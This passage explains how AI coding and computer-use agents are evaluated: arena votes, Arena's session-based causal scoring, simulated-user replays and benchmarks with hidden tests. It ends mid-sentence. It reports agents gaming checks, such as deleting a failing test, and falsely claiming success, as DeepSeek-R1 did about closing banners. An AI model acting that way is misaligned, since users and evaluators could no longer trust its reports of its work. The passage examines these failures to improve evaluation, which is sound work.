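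Each agent needs its own copy of the software, or one would start from the other's repair. Copies work for code and data but not for actions that affect other people. Both agents can correct the billing function, but they can't both refund the same customer, so the comparison has to stop before that step or simulate it.

### What the voter sees

The simplest option is to show voters only the final product, which is quick to judge and is what the user keeps. But the product may look fine even if the agent got its tests to pass by deleting a failing one. Voters would see the deletion in the record of the agent's steps if they read far enough.

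*CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing agents that operate computers, shows both. A judge can replay each run step by step, read the final message and open every file the agent delivered. The judge then prefers one side, calls a tie, rejects both or abstains, and an abstention returns the battle to the queue. Abstaining is useful for long tasks because judges who can't tell which run is better don't have to guess. In *CoArena*'s illustration of the judging page, one agent ignores a "nonstop" requirement and delivers nothing. That failure is easy to spot, but two finished repairs with different hidden faults are much harder to compare.

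### Waiting, reading and few votes

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work such a comparison involves. Users submit a dataset and a request, such as finding out what drives house prices. The user picks one model and the platform adds another. Both work in the same harness, LAMBDA. The platform shows the results in random order and hides the models' names until the user votes. Each result includes a report, the code, any other files the agent made and a log of its actions.

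The average analysis took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and the average report had 13 pages and 3,189 words. Reading both reports in full takes about 25 minutes at 250 words a minute, so many voters probably skimmed. Once one agent had finished, some users stopped the other instead of waiting, and 80.6% of these stops came within ten minutes.

Confirming a 50-point lead takes about 510 decisive votes. If every voter waited 12 minutes and read both reports, the voting would take more than 300 hours of people's time. Longer tasks also cost more to run. Claude Fable 5.2's median task in Arena's Coding Index cost $33.11, and at that price 510 runs by that model alone would cost about $17,000.

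In four months, DSArena collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, or about 31 votes per pair of models. Arena's text leaderboard has about 4,500 times as many votes. But the gaps between models on DSArena were wide, so its votes separated the models more clearly than the same number would in chat. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons. It led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points (95% interval 73 to 196) and last-place Gemini 3.1 Pro by 694. By Lee's rule, about 80 direct votes are enough to detect a 133-point lead.

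The middle of the ranking is much less certain. GPT-5.6 Terra was 16 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, and confirming that lead would take about 5,000 votes directly comparing the two, more than twice DSArena's total. The published intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because they treat all votes as independent even though each user cast 2.6 on average.

If small differences per step add up over a long task, they would produce wide gaps. Wide gaps could also arise because some models consistently present their work better.

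### What won votes on data analyses

Users could give reasons for their votes, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. They chose "more complete" in 60.9% of these, "more accurate" in 48.5%, "better charts" in 31.8% and "faster" in 11.1%. When Sun and colleagues ranked the models using only votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol came first instead of Claude Opus 5. Those votes still reflected users' impressions of accuracy, since nobody checked the numbers before voting.

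The researchers then looked for measurable features that predicted the winner. Their method resembles style control. For each feature, such as the number of figures, they computed

z = (log(1 + q_A) − log(1 + q_B)) / s

where q_A and q_B are the two counts and s is the standard deviation of the log difference across all comparisons. They added nine such terms to the Bradley–Terry formula at once, along with a term for screen position.

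The table converts the main results into shares of votes. The middle column shows how often the analysis with more of a feature won, without adjustment. The last column shows the share of votes an analysis would win against one from an equally strong model if it had one standard deviation more of that feature and the same amount of the other features.

| Feature | Unadjusted win rate | Adjusted share of votes (95% interval) |
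|---|---|---|
| More figures | 57.2% | 62.7% (58–68%) |
| Longer running time | 69.3% | 61.4% (56–67%) |
| More tables | 68.7% | 61.2% (57–66%) |
| More files | 67.2% | 55.4% (50–61%) |
| More tool calls | 64.1% | 51.9% (43–61%) |
| More words | 68.3% | 44.8% (34–56%) |

Figures, tables and longer running times each clearly raised the odds of winning. The effect of figures was about 90 Arena points, roughly twice what LMSYS estimated for length in chat, although the two studies scaled their features differently. Reports with more words won often, but the adjusted estimate shows no clear benefit from word count itself.

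As with length in chat, these are only correlations. The fit can't distinguish a decorative chart from a useful one, such as a chart of monthly refunds that shows the billing company something it would have missed in a list.

Running time is even harder to interpret, since nobody wants a longer wait for its own sake, but a longer run may include more checks or a better statistical model. In one housing-price task, the recorded reason for the vote included the winner's diagnostic tests and its comparison of several predictive models. The voting procedure also favours slow agents, because users have to wait for both analyses before they can compare them, so choosing the faster one saves no time. At work, an engineer would wait for only one agent and might well prefer an adequate answer after five minutes.

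### When better charts and better statistics conflict

Sun and colleagues also had three LLM judges vote on 500 of the comparisons. Each judge agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. When two reports had different numbers of figures, people chose the one with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls, and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support.

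In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%.

One of the 500 comparisons shows what people can overlook. It involved survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death or a cancelled subscription. The data are incomplete because the event hasn't happened for some people when the study ends. The user preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other report, and two of them said it handled the incomplete data properly and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. A user without training in statistics would be unlikely to notice either point.

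But 40.5% of 37 is only 15 pairs, and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 57%. People choosing at random would often produce a similar result. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people prefer good charts to correct statistics, but better evidence that they don't reliably choose the report LLM judges consider more correct.

This comparison also relies only on the judges' view of correctness. They selected the 37 pairs and decided which report in each was more correct, so they were bound to do well. Some users may have known their data better than the judges did. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also ranked on the leaderboard, and LLM judges tend to favour their own work.

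The 500 comparisons also differ from the full data, probably too much to be chance. People chose the report with more pages in 68.9% of the eligible pairs in this sample, but in only 50.4% across all votes. They chose the report with more figures in 69.7% and 57.2%, respectively. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the researchers counted differently, so the size of the gap between people and judges is uncertain.

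*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operated a computer, and found that overall correctness was the main influence on preferences. People also liked agents that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when those agents completed about as much of the task as their rivals. The kind of task may explain much of why correctness mattered more to these voters than to those in DSArena. Voters can see from the screen whether an agent has renamed a folder, but a flawed survival analysis looks much like a sound one.

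### Whether voters agree with each other

If people disagree about which of two runs is better, one vote per battle is weak evidence about either run. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested for such disagreement by showing the same runs to several people.

The researchers paid people recruited online to submit tasks that required clicking through websites. Two agents then attempted each task in separate browsers. The voter saw each agent's final output and an animation of its steps, marked which steps had gone wrong, and chose the better agent or a tie. The researchers approved 213 responses but kept 109, from 98 people, after removing those with outages, logging problems or invalid answers.

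Surprisingly, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of the five models, all now obsolete, although it was the only one that couldn't process images. The harness gave every model a numbered list of the buttons, links and other elements on the page, so R1 could navigate without the screenshots that the other four received.

In later tests on pop-up banners, R1 consistently misled users by reporting that it had closed banners it couldn't detect. Anupam and colleagues didn't test whether such false reports won R1 its votes. A simpler explanation is that R1 came first by luck, without being the best agent or the most persuasive one. The five models had 109 battles, or about 44 each, which gives a standard error of at least 50 Arena points.

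To measure agreement, the researchers randomly selected 25 of the tasks and collected 165 new judgments from other people, who took 57 seconds on average. Pairs of these people made the same choice 57.6% of the time, and the majority matched the original vote on 63.2% of the tasks. With ties excluded, the figures rose to 83% and 100%.

Anupam and colleagues concluded that people mostly agree on which agent is better but differ on how large a difference must be before they stop calling it a tie. This is similar to the result on "both are bad" votes in chat, where voters' standards changed but their relative verdicts didn't. However, the perfect agreement comes from at most 25 tasks, and it doesn't show that the majority was right, since everyone saw the same animation and final message. Few people would check an agent's claims against its steps in 57 seconds.

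### Pages that look right and don't work

Software can give voters better evidence because they can try it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets voters run and edit the code, and it cites earlier studies in which people who only read a program often misjudged whether it was correct.

Copilot Arena, also from 2025, moved voting into developers' own editors, where, as Sun and colleagues describe it, developers compare two code completions. They know the surrounding project and have a reason to choose carefully, because the code may stay in it. But a completion is a short piece of code that a model suggests as the developer types, so these votes are weak evidence about an agent's ability to plan and finish a whole job.

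Code Arena, the platform for larger pieces of software, took over Arena's web-development leaderboard in November 2025. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, each model works as an agent that creates, reads and edits files until it has built a website or web application. Visitors can watch the work and use a live preview of the result. They then vote on whether it works, is easy to use and matches the request, and on its design. LMArena started a new leaderboard for these votes instead of merging them with votes from its older system, because the two systems used different environments.

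Suppose the billing company asks two agents for a page where customers can change their plan. Both pages show three plans, their prices and a confirmation button. The button on one page displays a thank-you message but never saves the customer's choice. A voter who clicks it sees what a working page would show. The voter would have to leave the page, return and check which plan is active to find the fault. If the broken page has the more attractive layout, it will probably win the vote.

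The problem grew in July 2026, when Arena extended Code Arena to applications with databases, user accounts and connections to outside services. Agents can now write the rules that decide which users may see which records. If an agent gets those rules wrong, one customer may be able to open another's invoices, and a voter who tests the application with a single account would not notice.

### Judges that use the application first

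Arena has since worked on using agents to click through applications. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave an application to a computer-use agent, which looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. The agent took up to 30 actions and recorded what happened after each one. They then gave this record and the code to an LLM judge. Most of the researchers worked at Arena, which presented the results on 12 November 2026.

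The first test was whether the record of use helps a judge predict people's votes. It used 6,858 Code Arena battles in which both websites built successfully and the user spent one to ten minutes with them. With only the code, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote correctly 65.6% of the time. A screenshot of the opening page raised this to 67.6%, and the record of use raised it to 69.1%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve. A reward model trained on earlier votes reached about 70% with the record.

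A gain of 3.5 percentage points is small for a judge that has tried out both websites. Some votes may depend on taste, which the agent could not predict by testing the buttons. Voters may also have missed faults that the agent found, in which case a better judge of function would disagree with them more often.

The other test is more relevant to whether the software works. Chi and colleagues collected complaints, such as a character falling through a platform, from people who had built games in Arena's Agent Mode. A language model turned the complaints into requirements, and a person checked them. The games failed 323 of the final 412 requirements and met the other 89.

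| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | With code only | After using the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements recognised | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements recognised | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from recognising broken features, which are the ones that matter when a page looks right. Even after using the game with a list of what to check, the judge missed 29% of them. Without the list, both kinds of judge still had difficulty finding the faults. Human voters don't have such a list either, only the request.

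All these faults were identified from user complaints, so the test doesn't cover problems that users failed to notice, such as a database rule that exposes someone else's invoices. It does show that predicting whether features work is different from predicting votes, and the paper notes that people may prefer the look of an application that is broken.

Using the application also helped agents repair it. When GPT-5.6 Luna could try the game after each change, it fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it checked only the code. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the games to judge whether the repairs had worked, which could favour the agent that had tested its work the same way. The advantage persisted when Sol judged from the code alone.

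### Voting on the model and the harness together

A voter who compares two runs can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. If m is the model's contribution to an agent's strength, h the harness's, and c a bonus or penalty for how well they suit each other, the gap that determines the expected vote is

(m_A + h_A + c_A) − (m_B + h_B + c_B)

DSArena and BrowserArena each ran all its models in a single harness, so h cancels out, but the c terms remain. A model that works poorly with LAMBDA would therefore rank too low for a company that plans to use another harness.

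The size of these effects is disputed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated the runs without changing anything. Switching the harness changed about as many results as running the same agent again, with some exceptions. The OpenCode harness was 8 to 9 percentage points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. But *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, choosing the best harness gained about as much as choosing the best model. The answer may depend on the harnesses and tasks compared, but both studies found that some harnesses suit particular models better.

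Studies agree more on cost. HarnessTax, Arena's September 2026 study, compared Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi and found that cost can depend considerably on the harness. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text to the model and took two to seven times as many turns. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% for Pi. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task among three other harnesses, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 percentage points.

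None of these studies measured votes, but a voter who doesn't pay for the tokens has little reason to mark down the expensive run. The extra tests may even win votes if they lead to a more detailed report. If two billing repairs look equally good and one cost 30 times as much, the voter calls a tie or chooses based on something else.

Code Arena's leaderboard mixes the two kinds of comparison. Since March 2026, it has included some OpenAI models labeled "codex-harness", which compete against models without that label. In July, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol with the label and, three weeks later, the same model at the same effort setting without it. The gap between those two scores estimates how much voters value the harness. This estimate applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol, since another model may suit the harness less well.

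## Ranking agents from live user sessions

An engineer voting on two billing repairs has to wait for both agents and read both repairs. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched on 4 June 2026, avoids this by having each user work with one agent on their own task. Arena scores the agent on what happens during the session.

### Why Arena stopped using battles for agents

Arena wanted an evaluation that could grow with the range and difficulty of the work people give to agents. A battle works well for comparing two short, separate answers, but a session in Agent Mode is a single thread that can last hundreds of turns. In *Closing Keynote* (2026), Arena co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang pointed out that an agent may make 100 tool calls before its user can tell whether it is succeeding. A vote on the whole run also can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

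Battles are also impractical when an agent's actions affect other people, and since 27 October users have been able to connect Arena's agents to their Gmail, Google Drive and calendar.

Users who see only one agent judge it by their own standards, a problem that battles avoided. Arena deals with this by assigning models at random, which spreads strict and lenient users, and easy and hard tasks, evenly across the models. If users become harder to please over time, as Chen and colleagues found in chat, the change affects all models then in use equally.

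### From a session to a score

When a user starts a session, Arena randomly picks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. It hides the model's name even after the user gives feedback. On every turn, the user can mark the task as a success or a failure. Arena splits the session into tasks and extracts several signals from the record, which includes the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands.

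Arena calls the method causal tracing. It treats the choice of model like a treatment in a medical trial and estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with an average one. For model t, Arena's estimate is

τ̂(t) = (Σ w_i Y_i over sessions with T_i = t) / (Σ w_i over the same sessions) − (Σ w_i Y_i over all sessions) / (Σ w_i over all sessions)

where i numbers the sessions, T_i is the model in session i, and Y_i is the outcome on one signal, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight w_i corrects for the fact that Arena assigns some models more often than others:

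w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i)

The denominator p_i(T_i) is Arena's probability of assigning that model in session i. The numerator q(T_i) is the model's probability in a fixed baseline, where every model is normally equally likely. The first fraction in the estimate is therefore the average outcome with model t, and the second is the average outcome across models, with each model weighted equally.

In this example, Arena has assigned three models to 1,000 sessions, and every user has marked the result:

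| Model | Probability of assignment | Sessions | Successes | Weight per session | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600 | 360 | 0.56 | 60% | +10 points |
| B | 30% | 300 | 150 | 1.11 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 40 | 3.33 | 40% | −10 points |

The raw success rate over all sessions is 55% because the best model ran most of them. The weights give each model the same total influence, which lowers the average to 50%. Each model's effect is its success rate minus that average. Arena calculates the 95% intervals as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about ±4.5 points for A, ±5 for B and ±7 for C.

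The weights also matter when the assignment probabilities change over time. If A ran most of its sessions in a week of easy tasks, the weights make each week count in proportion to its share of all sessions. They can't correct for the weeks before a model joined, when it could not be assigned. Arena therefore gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Arena calculates one effect per signal and averages the effects with equal weights to get what it calls net improvement. The same formula could separate the effects of the model, the tools and the instructions if Arena assigned each at random and multiplied one ratio per component into w_i. So far, Arena has used the formula only to rank orchestrators.

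### The signals

The leaderboard began with five signals and has used four since 18 November 2026, when Arena introduced the current version as the Agent Arena Index. Three depend on what the user thinks of the work. The fourth, bash reliability, depends on the agent's environment, since bash is the program that runs the agent's commands and returns any errors.

| Signal | Definition at launch | Source | In the index since 18 November |
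|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last approval or disapproval of the task, given with a button | User's opinion | Yes, as task completion |
| Praise against complaint | Whether messages such as "looks great" outnumber messages such as "this is broken" | User's opinion | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User's opinion | Yes, with a new definition |
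| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after an error it caused, with a penalty for giving up | Environment | Yes, as bash reliability, with a new definition |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Environment | No |

Dropping tool hallucination from the score raised the share that depends on users' opinions from 60% to 75%. The name "task completion" is also misleading, because the signal records whether the user pressed the approval button. If the engineer approves a billing repair that doesn't work, the task still counts as complete.

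None of the four signals measures whether the final result is correct. Bash reliability comes closest to an objective measure, but an agent that edits the wrong function still gets a perfect score on it if it mistypes no commands.

### Two scores that ignored good work

In the autumn, Arena found that two of its signals gave agents no credit for avoiding problems. Until 30 September, steerability measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so an agent gained nothing by needing no corrections, and one that made many mistakes had many chances to pass.

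Suppose two agents each take 1,000 turns. Users correct agent A 100 times and accept 60 of its fixes. They correct agent B 300 times and accept 210. Under the old definition, A scores 60% and B 70%, although B's users had to intervene three times as often. If every turn counts, and a turn fails when the user has to correct it, A scores 90% and B 70%. Arena's new definition also covers every turn that Arena can judge, but it counts repeated corrections more heavily than one that the agent resolves immediately. Arena said that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections than others and that the old score had not reflected this advantage.

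The bash signal had the same fault until 12 October. It measured how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, so sessions without errors didn't count toward the score. Any successful command also counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. The new score is the number of failures per command, which gives agents credit for error-free sessions.

Arena also changed how it identifies failures. Its earlier rules flagged correct tests and empty searches as mistakes. But a test written to reproduce the double charge should fail, and a search that finds no second payment request may give the agent the information it needed. The rules also missed errors in chains of commands, where a later command can hide an earlier one's failure. An LLM judge now considers each command's purpose, its result and who caused any error. Arena says this is more accurate. The change altered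 many models' scores, and the environment signal now relies on a model's interpretation.

Random assignment could not have prevented either fault. It makes sessions comparable at the start, but the model then influences which sessions contain a correction or an error. Users correct a reliable agent mainly on the hardest tasks, so its fixes may succeed less often than those of an agent that makes mistakes on easy ones. A fair score has to include every session that began with the model, or at least not select sessions based on something the model caused.

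The new bash score still has a weakness of this kind, because the agent chooses how many commands to run. An agent with five failures in 50 commands has a failure rate of 10%, and it could halve that rate by successfully running another 50 commands that only list files.

### Standings and costs

At launch, GPT-5.5 at high effort led 18 entries with a net improvement of 10.7 points, and Grok 4.3 was last at −25.1. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models. The table shows the top four and two cheaper models:

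| Model and effort | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | +12.19 | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 (high) | +12.01 | $2.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | +11.95 | $3.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | +10.86 | $1.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (max) | +6.74 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (xhigh) | +4.28 | $0.04 |

Only 0.24 points separated the top three models. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model had about 36,600. For a yes-or-no signal with a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.5 points if every session produced a result, and ±1.6 points if one in ten did. Averaging several signals narrows the interval somewhat, but the order of the top three probably meant little.

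Arena calculates costs from at most the first three tasks of a session. Later tasks cost more because the model has to process all the earlier material again on every turn. Users also stay longer with some models, so counting every task would make those models look expensive.

An overall rank also hides differences between kinds of work. In August, Arena introduced separate rankings for code (38.8% of tasks), chat (39.0%) and office work (69.1%), with some tasks in more than one category. Claude Opus 5 at high effort led overall and for office work, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first for code. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for code. For a company that needs an agent to fix a billing fault, the code ranking is therefore more relevant than the overall one, which includes creative writing and everyday research.

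Later in the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort led Arena's overall ranking with a score of +20.35 and a median cost of $6.17. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored +13.72 at a median cost of $0.75. The top score's rise from 12 to 20 points since August doesn't measure progress, because the models being ranked and two of the signals had changed.

The Coding Index of 22 November uses a different scale. Its points don't come from battles, so a lead of 100 doesn't mean 64% of votes. Arena based it on 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models:

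| Model and effort | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |

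Little of Fable 5.2's 107-point lead comes from task completion, where it scored 4 points above Opus 5.5 and 8 below Sonnet 5.5. If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores, Fable must have led Opus by an average of about 141 points on the other three. Fable's users may have praised it more or corrected it less, or it may have run its commands more cleanly. Those are real advantages, but a company that mainly wants its engineers to accept the repair would have little reason to pay four times as much for them.

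Arena also has its own product in this competition, a router called Max that chooses among models. In October, it advertised Max as reaching frontier performance in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost than the top models.

### What random assignment secures

Arena assigns models at random, so neither the user nor the difficulty of the task determines the model, and users can't favour a famous name. In ordinary usage data, by contrast, a company may give its hardest faults to its best model and then find that this model fails more often. All the orchestrators on Arena also work with the same tools. Given enough sessions with a result, a difference in average approval is therefore an effect of the model, at least for Arena's users and harness.

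Approval may not reflect finished work, and leaving out sessions without feedback can also distort a ranking. Suppose two models each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks, and users are satisfied only when their task is completed. For both models, 30% of satisfied users give feedback. Disappointed users of model A tend to leave, and only 10% give feedback, compared with 30% of model B's. A receives 180 approvals and 40 disapprovals, while B receives 180 and 120. If the score leaves out users who gave no feedback, A's apparent success rate is 82% and B's is 60%, even though both models completed the same number of tasks.

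Arena observed that users stay longer with some models, which makes such differences plausible but doesn't show how large they are. Adding signals from users' messages helps account for people who never press buttons, but not for those who close the page after a failed repair without sending another message.

A confident false report can affect all three opinion signals. Suppose agent A repairs the billing fault in 70 of 100 sessions and admits failure in the other 30, while agent B repairs it in 60 and presents 20 of its 40 failures as finished. If users believe what they read, B gets 80 approvals and A gets 70. B's users also have less reason to complain or correct it. Agents silently dropped a part in 8% of the multi-part requests that Arena examined. Some users surely notice, but those who don't will reward the agent that hid the omission. The separate Arena Alignment Index tracks deceptive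 completion, but it isn't one of the four signals in the main score.

Equal weights are also a problem because a point on one signal may not be worth the same as a point on another. A model that is 4 points better than average at task completion and 6 points worse at bash reliability, but average on the rest, scores −0.5 overall. The billing company might still prefer it, since a command that fails once and then works adds only a few seconds, whereas an abandoned repair leaves customers overcharged. Equal weights also give the most influence to whichever signal varies most between models. If models differ by 30 points on bash reliability and by 5 on task completion, bash reliability largely determines the order.

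Arena may also switch to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user keep working but complicates the experiment. Crediting the whole session to the original model would count its replacement's work in its favor, while dropping the session would exclude one of the original model's worst failures. Either choice could overrate an unreliable model, though the effect is small if switches are rare.

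A model's net improvement also changes when other models join or leave the comparison. If model D joins the three models in the earlier example with a success rate of 70%, the average rises from 50% to 55%, and A's effect falls from +10 to +5 even though A hasn't changed. The gap between A and B stays at 10 points, so their ranking doesn't change, but a company shouldn't treat +5 as a fixed measure of A's performance. In the June standings, removing Grok 4.3 alone would have lowered every other model's score by about 1.5 points.

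### Replaying recorded users

Researchers have also tried to reproduce such sessions in repeatable tests. Replaying the recorded messages is not enough by itself. For example, an engineer's request to undo a change to the tax calculation makes no sense to a new agent that never changed it.

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. They kept fewer than 1% of the sessions because each task needed a recoverable copy of the original code, a clear goal and a result that could be checked without outside services. A language model plays the user. After each agent turn, the model reads a summary of what happened and either sends a message or stays silent, following the original user's aims and the order in which they intervened.

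An LLM judge then checks the final code against a list of weighted goals, fixed before any agent is tested. The score is the total weight of the goals that the agent met. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent, with gentle reminders counting less than other corrections. Stronger agents generally met more goals and needed fewer corrections, which supports Arena's decision to reward agents for needing little steering.

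*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) gave the simulated user more freedom. The system works out from each recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. For example, if a review of the billing repair led the engineer to ask for a clearer error message, the simulated engineer makes that request only when the new agent's review raises the same point.

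To test this, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and one instructed to avoid them. If the simulated user is faithful, the second version should do better. It won 66.3% of the comparisons under SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, clearly more than chance, and 55.6% under SWE-Together's, which could easily be luck. However, in about half of the replays, SWE-WhatIf's user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

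The researchers then ranked five models on 58 tasks. For each replay, they multiplied the share of goals met, s, by a factor for the user's effort:

score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

The two counts are the messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 65% of the goals after four further messages from the simulated user, and the real user sent six, it scores 0.65 × 7/5, or 91%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals, 65.3% and 65.1%, but Opus needed slightly fewer messages and came first with 81.6 points to Sonnet's 78.0.

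### How closely the rankings agree

Kim and colleagues compared their order with Agent Arena's code ranking from October. They did the same for SWE-Together and for DeepSWE, a test of long engineering tasks without a user:

| Model | Agent Arena | SWE-WhatIf | SWE-Together | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
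| Kimi K3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's tau with Agent Arena | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by looking at every pair of models. Without ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed ones give −1. This τ is unrelated to the treatment effect, despite the shared symbol. Five models form ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf and Agent Arena disagree only on Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Luna, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. SWE-Together reverses two pairs, which gives 0.60. DeepSWE agrees on seven pairs, reverses two and ties one, and the version of tau that allows for ties gives 0.53.

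The difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is therefore due to the order of one pair of models. SWE-WhatIf put Sonnet 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Sol by only 0.8 points, on 58 tasks that each model attempted once. If those two had swapped places, its agreement with Agent Arena would also have been 0.60. A random order of five models reaches at least 0.80 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time. The results are consistent with the idea that a test with a realistic user agrees more closely with Agent Arena, but they can't establish it.

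Even if SWE-WhatIf and Agent Arena ranked many models identically, that wouldn't settle whether Agent Arena's ranking is valid. Both reward agents whose users need to intervene less, and SWE-WhatIf assumes that the recorded user accepted anything they didn't object to. If the user missed a fault in the original session, the replay won't require the new agent to avoid it. The two rankings could therefore agree because neither penalizes faults that users overlook. DeepSWE might agree less with Agent Arena because it does penalize those faults, or because it has no user to clarify the request.

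The match provides some independent evidence because SWE-WhatIf's simulated user reads every command and its result, and a separate judge checks the final code. A false report should therefore have less influence there than on a real user who only skims the work. Kim and colleagues conclude only that their ranking may better reflect how real users judge coding agents. Checking whether those users judge correctly requires tests of the end state.

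The study also found that the best model depended on how people work. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on something that came up during the work, but fourth on the 23 where at least one did. Sol and Luna took the first two places when the opening request was detailed, and Opus and Sonnet did when it was brief. An engineer who writes a full specification for the billing repair may therefore need a different model from a colleague who adds requirements along the way, and a ranking averaged over all users won't exactly fit either of them.

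Sixteen people replayed part of one of their own sessions with three agents whose names were hidden. Fourteen ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their work, but they had seen at most three turns from each agent, too few to show whether that model would finish a long repair.

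## Tests that check whether the task was done

An engineer may approve a billing fix that doesn't work, and so may a simulated user modelled on that engineer. Test designers avoid this problem by using a program to check the result instead of asking for approval. For a billing fix, the program moves a customer to another plan in the middle of the month, counts the resulting charges and records a success if there is exactly one.

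### The parts of a test

The designer prepares a starting environment. For the billing fault, this is a copy of the company's code, a database of invented customers and the tools an engineer would normally have. Every run begins from an identical copy, so no agent benefits from another's work. The instruction states the goal and should cover everything the test will check. A limit on tokens or time ends runs that are making no progress. It also affects the score, because an agent that needs two hours will fail if it gets one. When the agent stops, a checking program inspects the end state.

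A test with an automatic checker still needs a good deal of human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose a harness for each new model and adjust the harness on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on every task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Programs and people look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to change those scores. The staff also check that the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

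### From a fault report to hidden tests

Benchmark designers often start from a bug that someone has already fixed, because the accepted fix shows that the task is possible and helps them write the tests. SWE-bench Verified does this with bugs from open-source projects.

For the billing fault, the designer would restore the code as it stood before the company's engineers fixed it, and delete every later version so that the agent can't look up the answer. The agent receives the original report, which says that some customers pay twice when they change plans mid-month. It works until it declares the repair finished or reaches the limit. The checker then adds tests that the agent has never seen and runs them:

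| Hidden test | Old code | Engineers' repair | Agent's 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who changes plans mid-month pays once | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A payment request repeated after a timeout counts once | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A customer who buys two licences in one day pays for both | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A customer who has cancelled pays nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first two tests detect the fault, since they fail on the old code and pass on the engineers' repair. The other two catch damage to features that already worked. The 24-hour rule ignores a customer's second payment within a day, which makes it fail one test. The run therefore counts as a failure, however good the agent's closing message was.

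An engineer who votes that afternoon would probably miss this fault, but the checker can simulate the purchase immediately. It does so only because the designer thought to include the third test, without which the 24-hour rule would pass.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators summarise repeated runs in two very different ways. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

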